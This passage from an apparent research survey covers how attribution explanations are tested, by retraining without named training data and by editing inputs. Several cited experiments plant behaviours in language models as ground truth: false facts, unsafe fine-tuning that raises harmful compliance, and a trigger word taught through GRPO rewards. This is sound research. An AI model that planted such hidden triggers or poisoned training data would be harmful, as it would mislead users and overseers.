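Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured MAGIC again in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, a follow-up that shares an author with the first paper. They retrained 300 models at each removal size. They also introduced SPELL, which saves computation by differentiating combinations of predictions and estimating the separate scores from them.

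| Model and data | Method | LDS, 1% removed | LDS, 5% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | MAGIC | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | SPELL, at a fifth of the passes | 0.454 | 0.371 |
| GPT-2-style model, short stories | MAGIC | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| GPT-2-style model, short stories | SPELL, at a fifth of the passes | 0.545 | 0.549 |

MAGIC's compute requirements are suited to explaining a single prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom report that each prediction takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. The method also requires smooth training, in which a small change to an example's weight has a small and regular effect. Many standard training procedures must be adapted to meet this requirement.

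A high LDS gives only limited support for the removal test, because the score is computed by deleting random images. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, most of them irrelevant to any given prediction, and their small effects partly cancel. The top 500 images for one prediction all push it in the same direction, so deleting them changes the model much more. The average of ten ratings failed in this situation. MAGIC's forecasts are good evidence about which examples matter, but finding out what happens without the top 500 still requires retraining.

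### DATE-LM's counterfactual-rate experiment

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes the LDS from retrieval benchmarks, which check whether a method puts known supporting examples at the top of its list. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used both retrieval and retraining in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models. They planted false facts so they would know which training examples were responsible.

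They chose 20 answers, such as "Microsoft" and "Italy", and collected simple factual prompts that have those answers. In half of the training examples for each answer, they substituted one particular wrong answer, such as "Canada" for "Italy". They added 3,000 unrelated facts, which brought the training set to 5,473 examples. They fine-tuned three language models on this set and kept the held-out questions to which a model gave the planted wrong answer in all five inference runs. They then deleted the ten top-ranked examples for each of the 20 answers and retrained. The counterfactual rate is the share of those questions that still got the planted answer.

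| Ranking method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 0.179 | 0.222 | 0.273 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.133 | 0.283 | 0.202 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.170 | 0.241 | 0.325 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.127 | 0.102 | 0.010 |
| LESS (gradient similarity adapted to language models) | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.230 |
| DataInf (approximate influence function) | 0.155 | 0.194 | – |
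| EK-FAC (approximate influence function) | 0.155 | 0.148 | – |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution finds the data responsible for the false answers. The comparison between methods gives this some support. On the 8B model, removing the examples chosen by cosine similarity nearly eliminated the planted answers, while removing those chosen by word matching left 27% of them.

The size of the fall is harder to interpret. The rate before removal was 1 because the experiment kept only questions that a model always got wrong in the planted way. The experiment also had no random control. The training set contained an average of about 62 false examples per answer, so ten deletions could remove at most about a sixth of them, yet every rate fell below 0.33. In Li and colleagues' experiment with poisoned science questions, deleting 22% of the poisoned examples hardly changed the planted behaviour.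 Much of the fall in DATE-LM may therefore come from retraining itself, since a second model trained on the same data would probably not repeat all of the first one's errors.

There were also few questions on which to measure the two smaller models. Judging from the reported percentages, there were about 275 held-out questions, and Pythia-1B could have consistently given the planted answer to at most about 25 of them. The difference between 0.179 and 0.124 therefore amounts to one or two questions.

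Another of the benchmark's experiments shows that retrieval cannot replace retraining, because the text that states a fact most plainly is not always the text that the model's answer depends on most. On a set of true facts, BM25 found 78% of the supporting examples for Pythia-1B within its top 50, and LESS found 17%. But after retraining without each method's top ten, the model gave the right answer less often without LESS's examples (37%) than without BM25's (49%). This reversed the order of the two methods, though again there was no random control.

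### Seed noise in a single prediction

DATE-LM's safety experiment shows how misleading one retraining can be, although it measures a broad behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on harmless conversations and a small number of unsafe ones, complied with 60.0% of a set of harmful requests. When it was fine-tuned without any of the unsafe conversations, it complied with 56.0%. One ranking method identified the unsafe examples almost perfectly, with a detection score of 0.98 out of 1. But when the researchers deleted the 30 examples it ranked highest and retrained, compliance rose to 74.0%. Differences between training runs are a likelier cause of that rise than the removal of unsafe examples. The reported averages cover five inference runs per model, so they don't average out differences between training runs.

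Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, separate the two sources of variation. The output after training on a subset $S$ with seed $\xi$ is

$$f(S,\xi)=F(S)+\varepsilon(S,\xi),$$

where $F(S)$ is the average over seeds and $\varepsilon$ is the seed noise. They compare the variance of the noise with the variance that comes from changing the subset, and call the ratio $\lambda$. For the typical test input, $\lambda$ was 3.43 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2. So on CIFAR-10 the choice of seed affected an individual prediction more than the choice of training subset did.

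Seed noise also makes good attribution methods look poor. If researchers average over $R$ seeds per subset, the measured correlation is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. With $\lambda=3.43$, a method that predicted the average output perfectly would score only 0.48 with one seed and 0.77 with five. This formula is for Pearson correlation, but the effect on the LDS is similar. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two seeds per subset and correct for it, which reproduces a standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

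For one prediction, the question is how many retrainings a reliable comparison needs. Suppose the margin varies between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the researcher wants to detect a change of size $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% level. This means that a real change of that size will be detected four times in five, and that when there is no change the test will wrongly report one time in twenty. With $n$ models trained on the full data and $n$ on the reduced data,

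$$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $\delta=\sigma$, this gives 15.7, or about 16 retrainings per arm (17 if we account for $\sigma$ being an estimate). With 16 per arm, adding a random-deletion arm brings the total to 48. Detecting a change half as large takes about 63 per arm. The film-review explanation in the earlier worked example predicted a fall of 1.2. If the seed standard deviation were 0.3, that fall would be four standard deviations, and a few runs per arm would be enough to detect it.

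Training the full-data and reduced-data models in pairs that share a seed, and analysing the difference within each pair, can reduce the number of training runs needed. If the two margins in a pair correlate at 0.5, about ten pairs are enough to detect a change of one standard deviation. *LoRIF* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 50 seeds. For each seed, the experiment included one full-data model and 50 models that each lacked one example, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Few researchers would have enough compute to do this for a large language model.

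### Which retrained model is the right reference

Researchers disagree about what attribution scores should predict. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that the starting parameters and batch composition change even the true effect of removing an example. It recommends treating every attribution score as a distribution and checking its variance before trusting it. On this view, a single retrained model is one draw from that distribution. Most researchers, by contrast, compute the LDS using the average over seeds as the reference.

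Ilyas and Engstrom object that an average over many models describes the training procedure, while people often want to know about the model they have. They therefore fix the starting parameters, the data order and every other random choice, so that the output changes only when the data change. The same-seed result is also more general in one sense, because perfect forecasts for many individual models can be averaged into a perfect forecast of the average, but that average forecast alone doesn't show how any one model would have changed. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) similarly say, in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, that the LDS cannot assess attribution for a specific trained model.

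Mlodozeniec and colleagues want to consider the whole distribution of outputs across retrained models. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the retrained models' predictions vary much more, so comparing averages alone would have ranked that point too low. They found handwritten digits with the same property in MNIST, a standard image dataset, and retraining confirmed the predicted changes in variance.

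A combined explanation concerns one prediction by one existing model, so the rerun with the original seed is the right reference for testing it. If training is not smooth, however, deleting almost any example could change the course of the run, and the change in margin would then have little to do with what the model learned from that example. Random deletions with the same seed reveal this problem, because their effects would be about as large as the effect of deleting the named examples. The average over new seeds tests whether a model trained on the same data would usually learn the same thing. If the margin falls sharply with the original seed but not on average, the explanation may be right about this model but should not be taken to mean that the data generally produce the behaviour.

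### Side effects of deleting data

A smaller training set changes more than the information available to the model, and each side effect can move the margin.

**Class balance.** Deleting mostly negative reviews shifts the mix of labels, which is why the random deletions in the worked example matched it.

Removing examples also reduces the number of parameter updates if the number of epochs (passes through the data) stays fixed. Three epochs over 8,000 examples in batches of eight take 3,000 updates. After 400 examples are removed, three epochs take 2,850. The researcher can keep the number of updates at 3,000 instead, but then the model sees each remaining example more often. Deleting the same number of examples at random has the same side effect, so the comparison with that control is still fair.

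**Learning-rate schedule.** The learning rate sets the size of each update and usually falls during training. If removing data shortens the run, the rate falls faster when the schedule is scaled to the run's length, or doesn't reach its lowest value when the schedule is fixed. An experiment can keep every setting identical, as *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* did, and still train the retrained model differently from the original.

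**Data order.** Removing one example from a list shifts all the later ones, so nearly every subsequent batch changes. Even with the same seed, the change in margin then includes the effect of the new order. *LoRIF* avoids this by deleting the example from its original batch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven, and leaving the other batches unchanged. Chen and colleagues keep all the batches as they were and give the removed examples a weight of zero.

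The last two methods also preserve the step count and the schedule, which makes them the best choice when the researcher controls the training code. The researcher still has to decide how to average the gradient when a batch is missing an example. If a batch of eight loses one example, dividing the total gradient by eight produces a smaller update, while dividing by seven gives the remaining examples more weight. The difference is negligible when removing one example, but not when removing a set that fills half of some batches. The specification should include this choice, along with the seed and the schedule.

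### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

Full retraining is out of the question for most large language models, so researchers use procedures that resemble it.

| Substitute | What the researcher does | What it fails to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the last stage | Deletes examples from the final stage of training and repeats only that stage | The effect of anything the model saw earlier |
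| Masking gradients from a checkpoint | Resumes a saved run and gives the named examples zero weight from then on | Their effect before the checkpoint |
| Unlearning | Trains the finished model to do worse on the named examples | What the other data would have taught in their absence |
| Tail-patching | Trains the finished model a little further on the named examples | Removal itself, since it adds influence |
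| Proxy model | Runs the test on a smaller or similar model | The particular model that made the prediction |

Retraining only the last stage is sound when the explanation is about fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues did this for their GPT-2-style model, starting every run from the same pretrained parameters. It misleads when the model learned the relevant fact earlier. In DATE-LM, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85.5% of the factual questions correctly without fine-tuning on those facts, so deleting them from the fine-tuning set could not show where its knowledge came from. The benchmark's data-selection tests replace full pretraining with a final stage of 200 steps. Ilyas and Engstrom sometimes train for a few hundred steps before they start counting influence, because this makes training smooth. They note that their scores then cover only the data seen afterwards.

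Masking the named examples' gradients through an entire run is a full removal test and requires the same computation. Masking saves computation only when the run resumes from a checkpoint. The removal is still complete if the named examples first appear after the checkpoint, but if they appeared earlier, the saved parameters already contain part of their effect. In networks that normalise activations across a batch, a masked example can also still affect the other examples, because it contributes to the batch's averages.

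Unlearning takes much less compute but differs more from retraining. When a model is retrained without the attributed examples, the remaining data shape it from the start, and it may learn the same behavior from other examples. Unlearning instead suppresses the behavior in a model that already has it, so it can make a training example look necessary when the model would have learned the behavior anyway. It can also change only the output and leave the mechanism behind the behavior in place. Unlearning resembles the local adjustment that practical influence functions estimate, so agreement between an influence score and an unlearning test is only partly independent evidence.

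*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* uses tail-patching alongside retraining from scratch. A large tail-patch score shows that the examples can influence the output now, which is closer to showing sufficiency than necessity. Zhang, Deng and colleagues' study of limited access found that a proxy model of the same architecture family gave similar attribution scores even at a different size, while one from another family did not.

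*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting training examples with giving them more weight and with rewriting their responses. Rewriting keeps the number of examples and updates the same, but takes no less compute than deletion. It also tests something different, because the model learns from the new response, just as inverting a film rating does more than deleting it.

### When the model produces its own training data

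In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, whereas the data in the cases so far were fixed beforehand. In GRPO, a common version, the model generates a group of responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. A reward function scores them, and the update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Training on an early rollout therefore changes the rollouts the model generates later.

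Deleting a rollout therefore removes its own update and also changes the data that follow. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that calculations over a fixed record of the training data miss the second effect. A removal test has to specify whether it replays the recorded rollouts without the deleted ones or lets the model write new rollouts. Replaying isolates the effect of losing the deleted rollouts' updates. Letting the model write new rollouts shows what would have happened without the deleted ones, but it adds noise because every later response may differ.

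*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a set of tools for testing attribution in this setting. Nautiyal planted a behaviour in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. A short supervised warm-up on ten examples taught the model to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", and some rollouts containing "QZXBT" then received a bonus during GRPO. Nautiyal measured the share of 20 new prompts containing "frobnitz" that produced "QZXBT".

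In an earlier, closely matched setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered this share by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on three seeds, while removing an equal number of other rollouts, chosen at random, lowered it by 0.00 each time. This is good evidence that the rewarded rollouts as a group strengthened the behaviour. They were not necessary for it, since the share on the first seed was still about 0.65 without them, which Nautiyal attributes to the warm-up. The random control may have been too weak. In this implementation, a group whose rollouts all get the same reward contributes nothing to the update, so removing rollouts from such groups cannot change the model. A stricter control would remove only rollouts from groups with varied rewards.

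In the main runs, which differed only in seed, the planted behaviour appeared on 100%, 40% and 70% of the prompts. The standard deviation is 30 percentage points, about the size of the effects in the removal test, so a similar test without paired seeds would need around 16 runs per arm.

The attribution methods did poorly. When they ranked whole training steps, they picked out the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the chance rate. But a control that ranked steps by the size of their gradient, with no reference to the behaviour, did about as well and beat the best method on two of the three seeds. Large gradients came from steps in which rewards varied, and the bonus caused much of that variation. The methods found the steps in which the model learned something, but did not identify which rollouts in those steps caused it to learn the planted word.

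Scoring rollouts one by one gave unstable results. Nautiyal measured how often a method ranked a rollout with the behaviour above one without it, after correcting for each rollout's fluency. For the second seed the result was 0.62, where chance is 0.5, but a fresh set of rollouts from the same saved model gave 0.53, indistinguishable from chance. Before retraining without the top $k$ rollouts, a researcher should check that a second sample produces a similar ranking. If it doesn't, the removal test would test a set that the method chose largely by luck.

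## Editing the attributed parts of the input

An input edit needs only one more run of the trained model, whereas a removal test needs a new training run for every measurement. Researchers can therefore try dozens of edits on one prediction, and because the parameters stay fixed, they don't have to average out seed noise from training. However, each edit gives the model a substitute for the original input, and that substitute can itself change the output.

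### Four kinds of edit

Suppose a review ends with "The first hour drags, and I give it 3/10", and the explanation names the rating as the cause of a "negative" label.

| Edit | What the model reads | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "The first hour drags, and I give it" | The review without a rating |
| Masking | "The first hour drags, and I give it ____" | The review with its rating hidden |
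| Plausible replacement | "The first hour drags, and I give it credit" | The review with other text that fits the gap |
| Minimal counterfactual edit | "The first hour drags, and I give it 8/10" | The review with a different rating |

Masking replaces the attributed part with a constant, such as a special token in text or black pixels in an image. Plausible replacements usually come from a second model that fills the gap. A minimal counterfactual edit changes only one fact, and it often changes the output more than deletion does, as the inverted film ratings did.

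Much research on counterfactual edits looks for the smallest change that flips a prediction, which is a different task from testing a named cause. In *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) had language models rewrite inputs to change a BERT classifier's label. On news articles, a single request to Qwen3-32B flipped the label 16.4% of the time, and the edited articles had an average similarity of 0.864 to the originals, where 1 means the same meaning. When the model could retry with feedback on its failed attempts, it flipped 97.5% of the labels, but the similarity fell to 0.465. A search with that much freedom can find a flip whatever caused the original prediction, so a researcher testing an explanation has to choose which fact to change before seeing any output.

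### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores

Two standard scores summarise what happens when a model loses the attributed parts of an input or keeps nothing else. Let $f(x)_{\hat y}$ be the probability the model gives to its predicted label $\hat y$, and let $A$ be the attributed parts. In the notation of this report, the definitions that Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use are

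$$\mathrm{Comp}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus A)_{\hat y},\qquad \mathrm{Suff}=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(A)_{\hat y}.$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the attributed parts are removed, so a high score supports the explanation. Sufficiency is the drop when only those parts are kept, so a low score supports it.

In the earlier worked example, the classifier called a 60-word review "negative" with a margin of 2.4. With two labels, a margin $m$ corresponds to a probability of $1/(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.917 here. Deleting "3/10" lowered the margin to 1.0, a probability of 0.731, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.186. If the classifier gave "3/10" on its own a margin of 1.8, a probability of 0.858, the sufficiency score would be 0.059. Both the rating alone and the rest of the review would then still be classified as "negative", but the rating alone would keep the probability closer to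 its original value.

When the model is confident, an edit can have a large effect on the margin but barely change the probability. If the margin had started at 5.0, the same fall of 1.4 would have given a comprehensiveness of only 0.020. The margin is therefore the better measure for a single prediction.

The scores also depend on how much text the researcher removes, so Hase and colleagues average over several amounts. They remove between 5% and 50% of the tokens for comprehensiveness and keep between 5% and 50% for sufficiency. Sufficiency is more exposed to artifacts because 5% of a review hardly resembles a review.

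### Removing passages from a language model's context

Language models often answer from documents in their context, the text supplied with the question. In these cases, the attributed parts are usually whole sentences or passages. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, distinguish a passage that caused a statement from one that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but doesn't support it. A citation check would miss that sentence, but deleting it could show that it caused the statement.

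ContextCite scores the sentences in four steps:

1. Choose random subsets of the context's sentences, keeping each sentence half the time.
2. Delete the other sentences and compute the probability of the original response, word for word, without letting the model write a new one.
3. Convert each probability $p$ to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. The weights are the attribution scores.

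The penalty reduces the number of runs needed because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. When Llama-3-8B gave an answer about the weather in Antarctica with a context of 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer, and the effect of deleting both was close to the sum of the effects of deleting each one separately.

To test the scores, Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the $k$ highest-scoring sentences and measure the fall in the log-probability of the response. This fall is comprehensiveness on a logarithmic scale. A fall of 3 means the response became about 20 times less probable. They also compute the linear datamodeling score described earlier for training data, but delete sentences instead of training examples.

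The method can also explain one statement within a longer response, by measuring that statement's probability given the context and the response up to that point. This can make a passage in the context look unimportant. If the model repeated a date from the passage earlier in its response, it can copy the date from there after the passage is removed. A researcher who wants to know whether the passage mattered to the whole response should score the whole response or let the model write it again.

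Later methods reduce the number of runs. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting each passage separately, partly by using a smaller model to discard unpromising passages first. AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduce, learns how far each attention head's weights predict the effects of deletion. The score for passage $i$ is

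$$\tau_i=\sum_{h}\theta_h\,a_{h,i},$$

where $a_{h,i}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to the passage while the model writes the response, and $\theta_h$ is a coefficient learned from deletions on other examples. A new response then needs no further deletions. The same method can trace a final answer to sentences in the reasoning that the model wrote beforehand.

These scores predict the effect of deletion, so testing one prediction still requires deleting the named passage and running the model again. Accurate scores also reflect any errors that deletion introduces. If deleting a sentence changes the model's output because the remaining text is disjointed, a method trained to predict the effects of deletion will learn to predict that change, and will score better for it on a benchmark that uses deletion.

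### When a strange input changes the output

The main objection to input edits is that the output may change because the edited input is strange, rather than because of the part removed.

1. Deleting or masking a part often produces an input unlike anything in the training data.
2. Training constrains a model's outputs mainly on inputs that resemble its training data. On other inputs, the output depends more on accidents such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples.
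3. The change in output therefore combines the loss of the named part with the model's arbitrary response to a strange input.
4. A single edit measures only the combined change.

It follows that a large fall in the margin does not show that the named part mattered.

Hase and colleagues think a common version of this argument is too weak. In that version, we can't tell whether a fall came from lost information or from the unfamiliar input. They reply that for one trained model, the cause of the fall is clearly the researcher's change to the input. Asking what the model would have done if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a differently trained model.

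Hase and colleagues' own version adds the premise that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. On strange inputs, it partly reflects accidents of training. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. Suppose two models trained with different random seeds both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive. If the first gives the mask token 0.5 and the second gives it 0.9, the importance of "good" is 0.45 in the first model and 0.05 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word.

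This objection is a sound reason to distrust a raw score, but its strength depends on the edit. It is weaker for removing one of ten retrieved documents, which leaves an ordinary context, than for blacking out half of a photograph, which leaves an unusual image. The fourth premise also holds only if the researcher makes a single edit. The researcher can estimate how much of the change comes from strangeness by also making edits that leave the named part intact but make the input equally strange.

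### Evidence that edits mislead

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the problem could be for images. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier with 76.68% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for classification, and missing information cannot explain the original model's drop in accuracy. However, removing 90% of an image is an extreme edit, and the result does not measure how large the artifact is when an edit changes one small region.

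Smaller edits also distorted predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs. As they blacked out more patches, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle", "maze" and "carton", which resemble the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. They named this systematic distortion missingness bias.

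They ran the same test on a vision transformer, which reads an image as a set of tokens, one for each patch. This let them drop a patch's token instead of painting the patch black. The transformer mostly kept its original predictions, and when it changed one, the new label was usually related to the old one.

Missingness bias also undermined tests of explanations. Jain and colleagues removed the regions ranked highest by four LIME explanations: one from the model itself, one from a copy trained with another seed, one from the other architecture, and one random. On ResNet-50, removing these regions flipped predictions at roughly the same rate for all four, so the test did not distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, removing the regions ranked highest by the model's own explanation flipped the most predictions.

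For text, Hase and colleagues compared ways of removing random tokens from the inputs of two similar models, BERT and RoBERTa. They trained ten copies of each model on each of two datasets and measured how far accuracy fell. Substituting the mask token or blocking attention to the removed tokens reduced accuracy the least. Replacing a token's internal representation with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 percentage points more than using the mask token did, and deleting tokens lowered it by up to 4.7 points more than blocking attention did. BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained on text containing mask tokens, unlike most language models that generate text, so this ranking may not hold for newer models.

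Missingness bias still appears in newer experiments. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) again found masked images that ResNet-50 misclassified but vision transformers classified correctly when they discarded the masked tokens. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the bias in three kinds of medical model: a vision transformer, the language model Llama-3.1-8B, and XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. In one brain scan, blacking out irrelevant areas changed the vision transformer's prediction from "tumor" to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible.

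An edit can mislead even when the edited text reads normally. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording one sentence without changing its meaning altered 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The effect of the gender swap therefore doesn't by itself show gender bias.

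Larger edits also changed more answers. When Yang and colleagues reworded 5% of the tokens in clinical cases, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they reworded 60%, it changed 14%. They therefore compared each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the tokens. When they re-examined an earlier study of gender and writing style this way, only 5 of 120 tests found a larger effect from the targeted edit than from the paraphrase. All five involved exclamations and other expressive language on the smaller of two models.

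The study had only 100 clinical cases, so it could have missed small effects. Yang and colleagues also point out that a paraphrase can change a text's emphasis or meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. But their method did find effects that were clearly present. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer to "Is this patient male?" after 87% of gender swaps, 84 percentage points more than after paraphrases. Although these results cover many inputs, their main lesson for a single prediction is that an edit needs a control even when the edited text is fluent.

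### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). For every image in the training and test sets, ROAR replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, trains new models from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Because the new models are trained on altered images, the altered test images resemble their training data. If the attribution method is good, replacing the pixels it ranks highest should lower accuracy more than replacing randomly chosen pixels. Simple gradients, Integrated Gradients and a third common method did no better than random choice.

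The retrained models are not the one whose prediction needed explaining. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. One of their own examples shows how the two can come apart. They generated data with 16 features,

$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\,\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

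where the label depends on whether $z$ is positive, and only the first four entries of $\mathbf a$ are nonzero. Twelve features therefore carry no signal about $z$. When Hooker and colleagues removed these twelve first, the accuracy of the original linear model fell quickly, while retrained models lost nothing until the informative features began to go. They count this as a success for ROAR, because the steady accuracy of the retrained models correctly shows that a ranking with the uninformative features at the top is a poor one.

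The formula can also be read another way, because all 16 features contain the same noise, $\eta$. A least-squares model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four, so it gives the twelve nonzero weights. Removing them takes away information the original model uses, but a retrained model can learn to cancel the noise with the features that remain. ROAR correctly shows that the data still contain enough information, but the test without retraining is more accurate about what caused the original model's prediction.

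Retraining also creates new artifacts. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If an attribution method masks the outline of a bird, the model may identify the bird from the shape of the masked region.

The shape of the removed area affects the score in another way. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a bird dataset and retrained. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle, though neither choice used any information about the model. Blurring an attribution map cannot add information about the model either, but it makes the removed pixels clump together, and it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A better ROAR score may therefore mean only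 that the removed pixels were closer together.

### Generated replacements

A plausible replacement keeps the input looking normal, but it can change more than the named part. In the review about the slow first hour, filling the gap with "credit" removes the rating and adds praise. If the margin for "negative" then falls, the added praise alone may have caused the drop. The filling model also tends to base the replacement on the surrounding text, so after a page of complaints it may well supply another low rating, and the edit would change almost nothing.

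One answer is to average the prediction over many replacements, weighted by how likely each one is. In Hase and colleagues' comparison, accuracy under this method was regularly more than 10 points lower than under the best method. They use accuracy as a proxy for how strange an input is to the model, which may be unfair to this method. If a replacement changes "great" to "dull", the model should change its prediction, and accuracy then falls because the meaning has changed. Sridhar and colleagues found that simpler replacements, such as using an image's average colour or dropping words, reduced missingness bias inconsistently.

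Averaging also changes the test so that it measures the effect of the actual rating compared with the ratings a reviewer would probably have given after writing the rest of the review. This comparison can be reasonable, but the explanation has to specify it.

### Training or adjusting the model to accept masks

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on masked inputs from the start. They add a copy of each training example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed, and keep the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six datasets, but it reduced the harm from removing tokens by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing them.

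The explanation scores changed substantially. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness found by a random search fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence that strange inputs had heavily influenced the scores. But part of the fall could reflect a real change in the model. Training it to recover the original label from a few remaining tokens encourages it to use whatever evidence is left, so it may depend less on any one phrase than a normally trained model does. The method therefore suits a model that someone is about to train and wants to explain later, but it can't explain a prediction that a normally trained model has already made.

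Vision transformers need less adjustment because they can drop tokens. Jain and colleagues found that retraining on images with half the patches missing helped ResNet-50 considerably but made little difference to the transformer. However, in the medical experiments, letting models ignore missing parts was often less effective than correcting their outputs afterwards, and XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values made the bias worse on two datasets.

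Sridhar and colleagues introduce MCal, an output correction that leaves the original model unchanged. It transforms the label scores $z$ that the model gives an edited input into $Wz+b$, with $W$ and $b$ trained to reproduce the label that the model gave the unedited input. MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining did, and it takes far less compute.

MCal is trained to restore the original label whether or not the removed part produced it, so it can suppress the real effects that a test of an explanation is meant to detect, along with artifacts. The measure of its success compares how often each label appears before and after masking. If masking changes ten "tumor" predictions to "healthy" and ten "healthy" predictions to "tumor", the totals stay the same and the measured bias is zero. A corrected model can therefore have no measured bias and still give a misleading result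 for one patient's scan.

### Choosing an edit for one prediction

Each remedy changes the model or the question, so for a single existing prediction it is better to keep the original model and control for the edit. If the explanation concerns whether something was present, such as a document in the context, deleting it is the natural edit, provided the remaining text reads normally. If the explanation concerns what the text stated, such as a low rating, it is better to replace that fact with a neutral alternative. Masking is best kept for models that were trained with masks or can drop tokens.

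The controls should apply the same kind of edit to other parts of the same input. They should change as many tokens as the original edit, because larger edits change the model's answer more often. They should also match the original in whether those tokens are adjacent or scattered, because editing one block can remove more than editing scattered pieces. For text, it also makes sense to match the position roughly, since the last sentence of a review often carries the verdict. Paraphrasing the attributed part is a separate control that shows whether the model responded to the fact or only to its wording.

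The table below uses invented numbers for the 60-word review with a margin of 2.4.

| Edit to "3/10" | Change in margin | Control edit | Average change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | −1.4 | Delete 20 other spans, one at a time | −0.2 |
| Mask it | −2.1 | Mask 20 other spans, one at a time | −0.9 |
| Replace it with "5/10" | −1.3 | Change 20 other minor details, one at a time | −0.1 |
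| Write "three out of ten" | −0.1 | Reword 20 other spans, one at a time | −0.1 |

Before subtracting the controls, masking lowers the margin the most, but much of that drop also occurs when the mask covers irrelevant words. After subtracting the controls, all three edits that remove the low rating lower the margin by 1.2. Subtraction assumes that an edit's strangeness adds about the same amount wherever the edit falls, and the agreement between three different edits makes that assumption more credible. The last row indicates that the model responds to the rating's meaning. If writing "three out of ten" had lowered the margin by 1.3, the model would have depended on the exact characters "3/10", and the training-data part of the explanation should have named only reviews containing that string.

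If a language model samples its answers, the test also needs repeated runs of the unedited input, but these cannot replace the other controls. In their re-examination, Yang and colleagues found effects larger than sampling noise in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Measuring the margin between two answers is also more informative than counting how often the answer flips. When they swapped the gender in professional biographies, the log-odds that Qwen3-32B gave to "professor" over "nurse" shifted by about 0.5 in the direction of the stereotype, while the label flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase.

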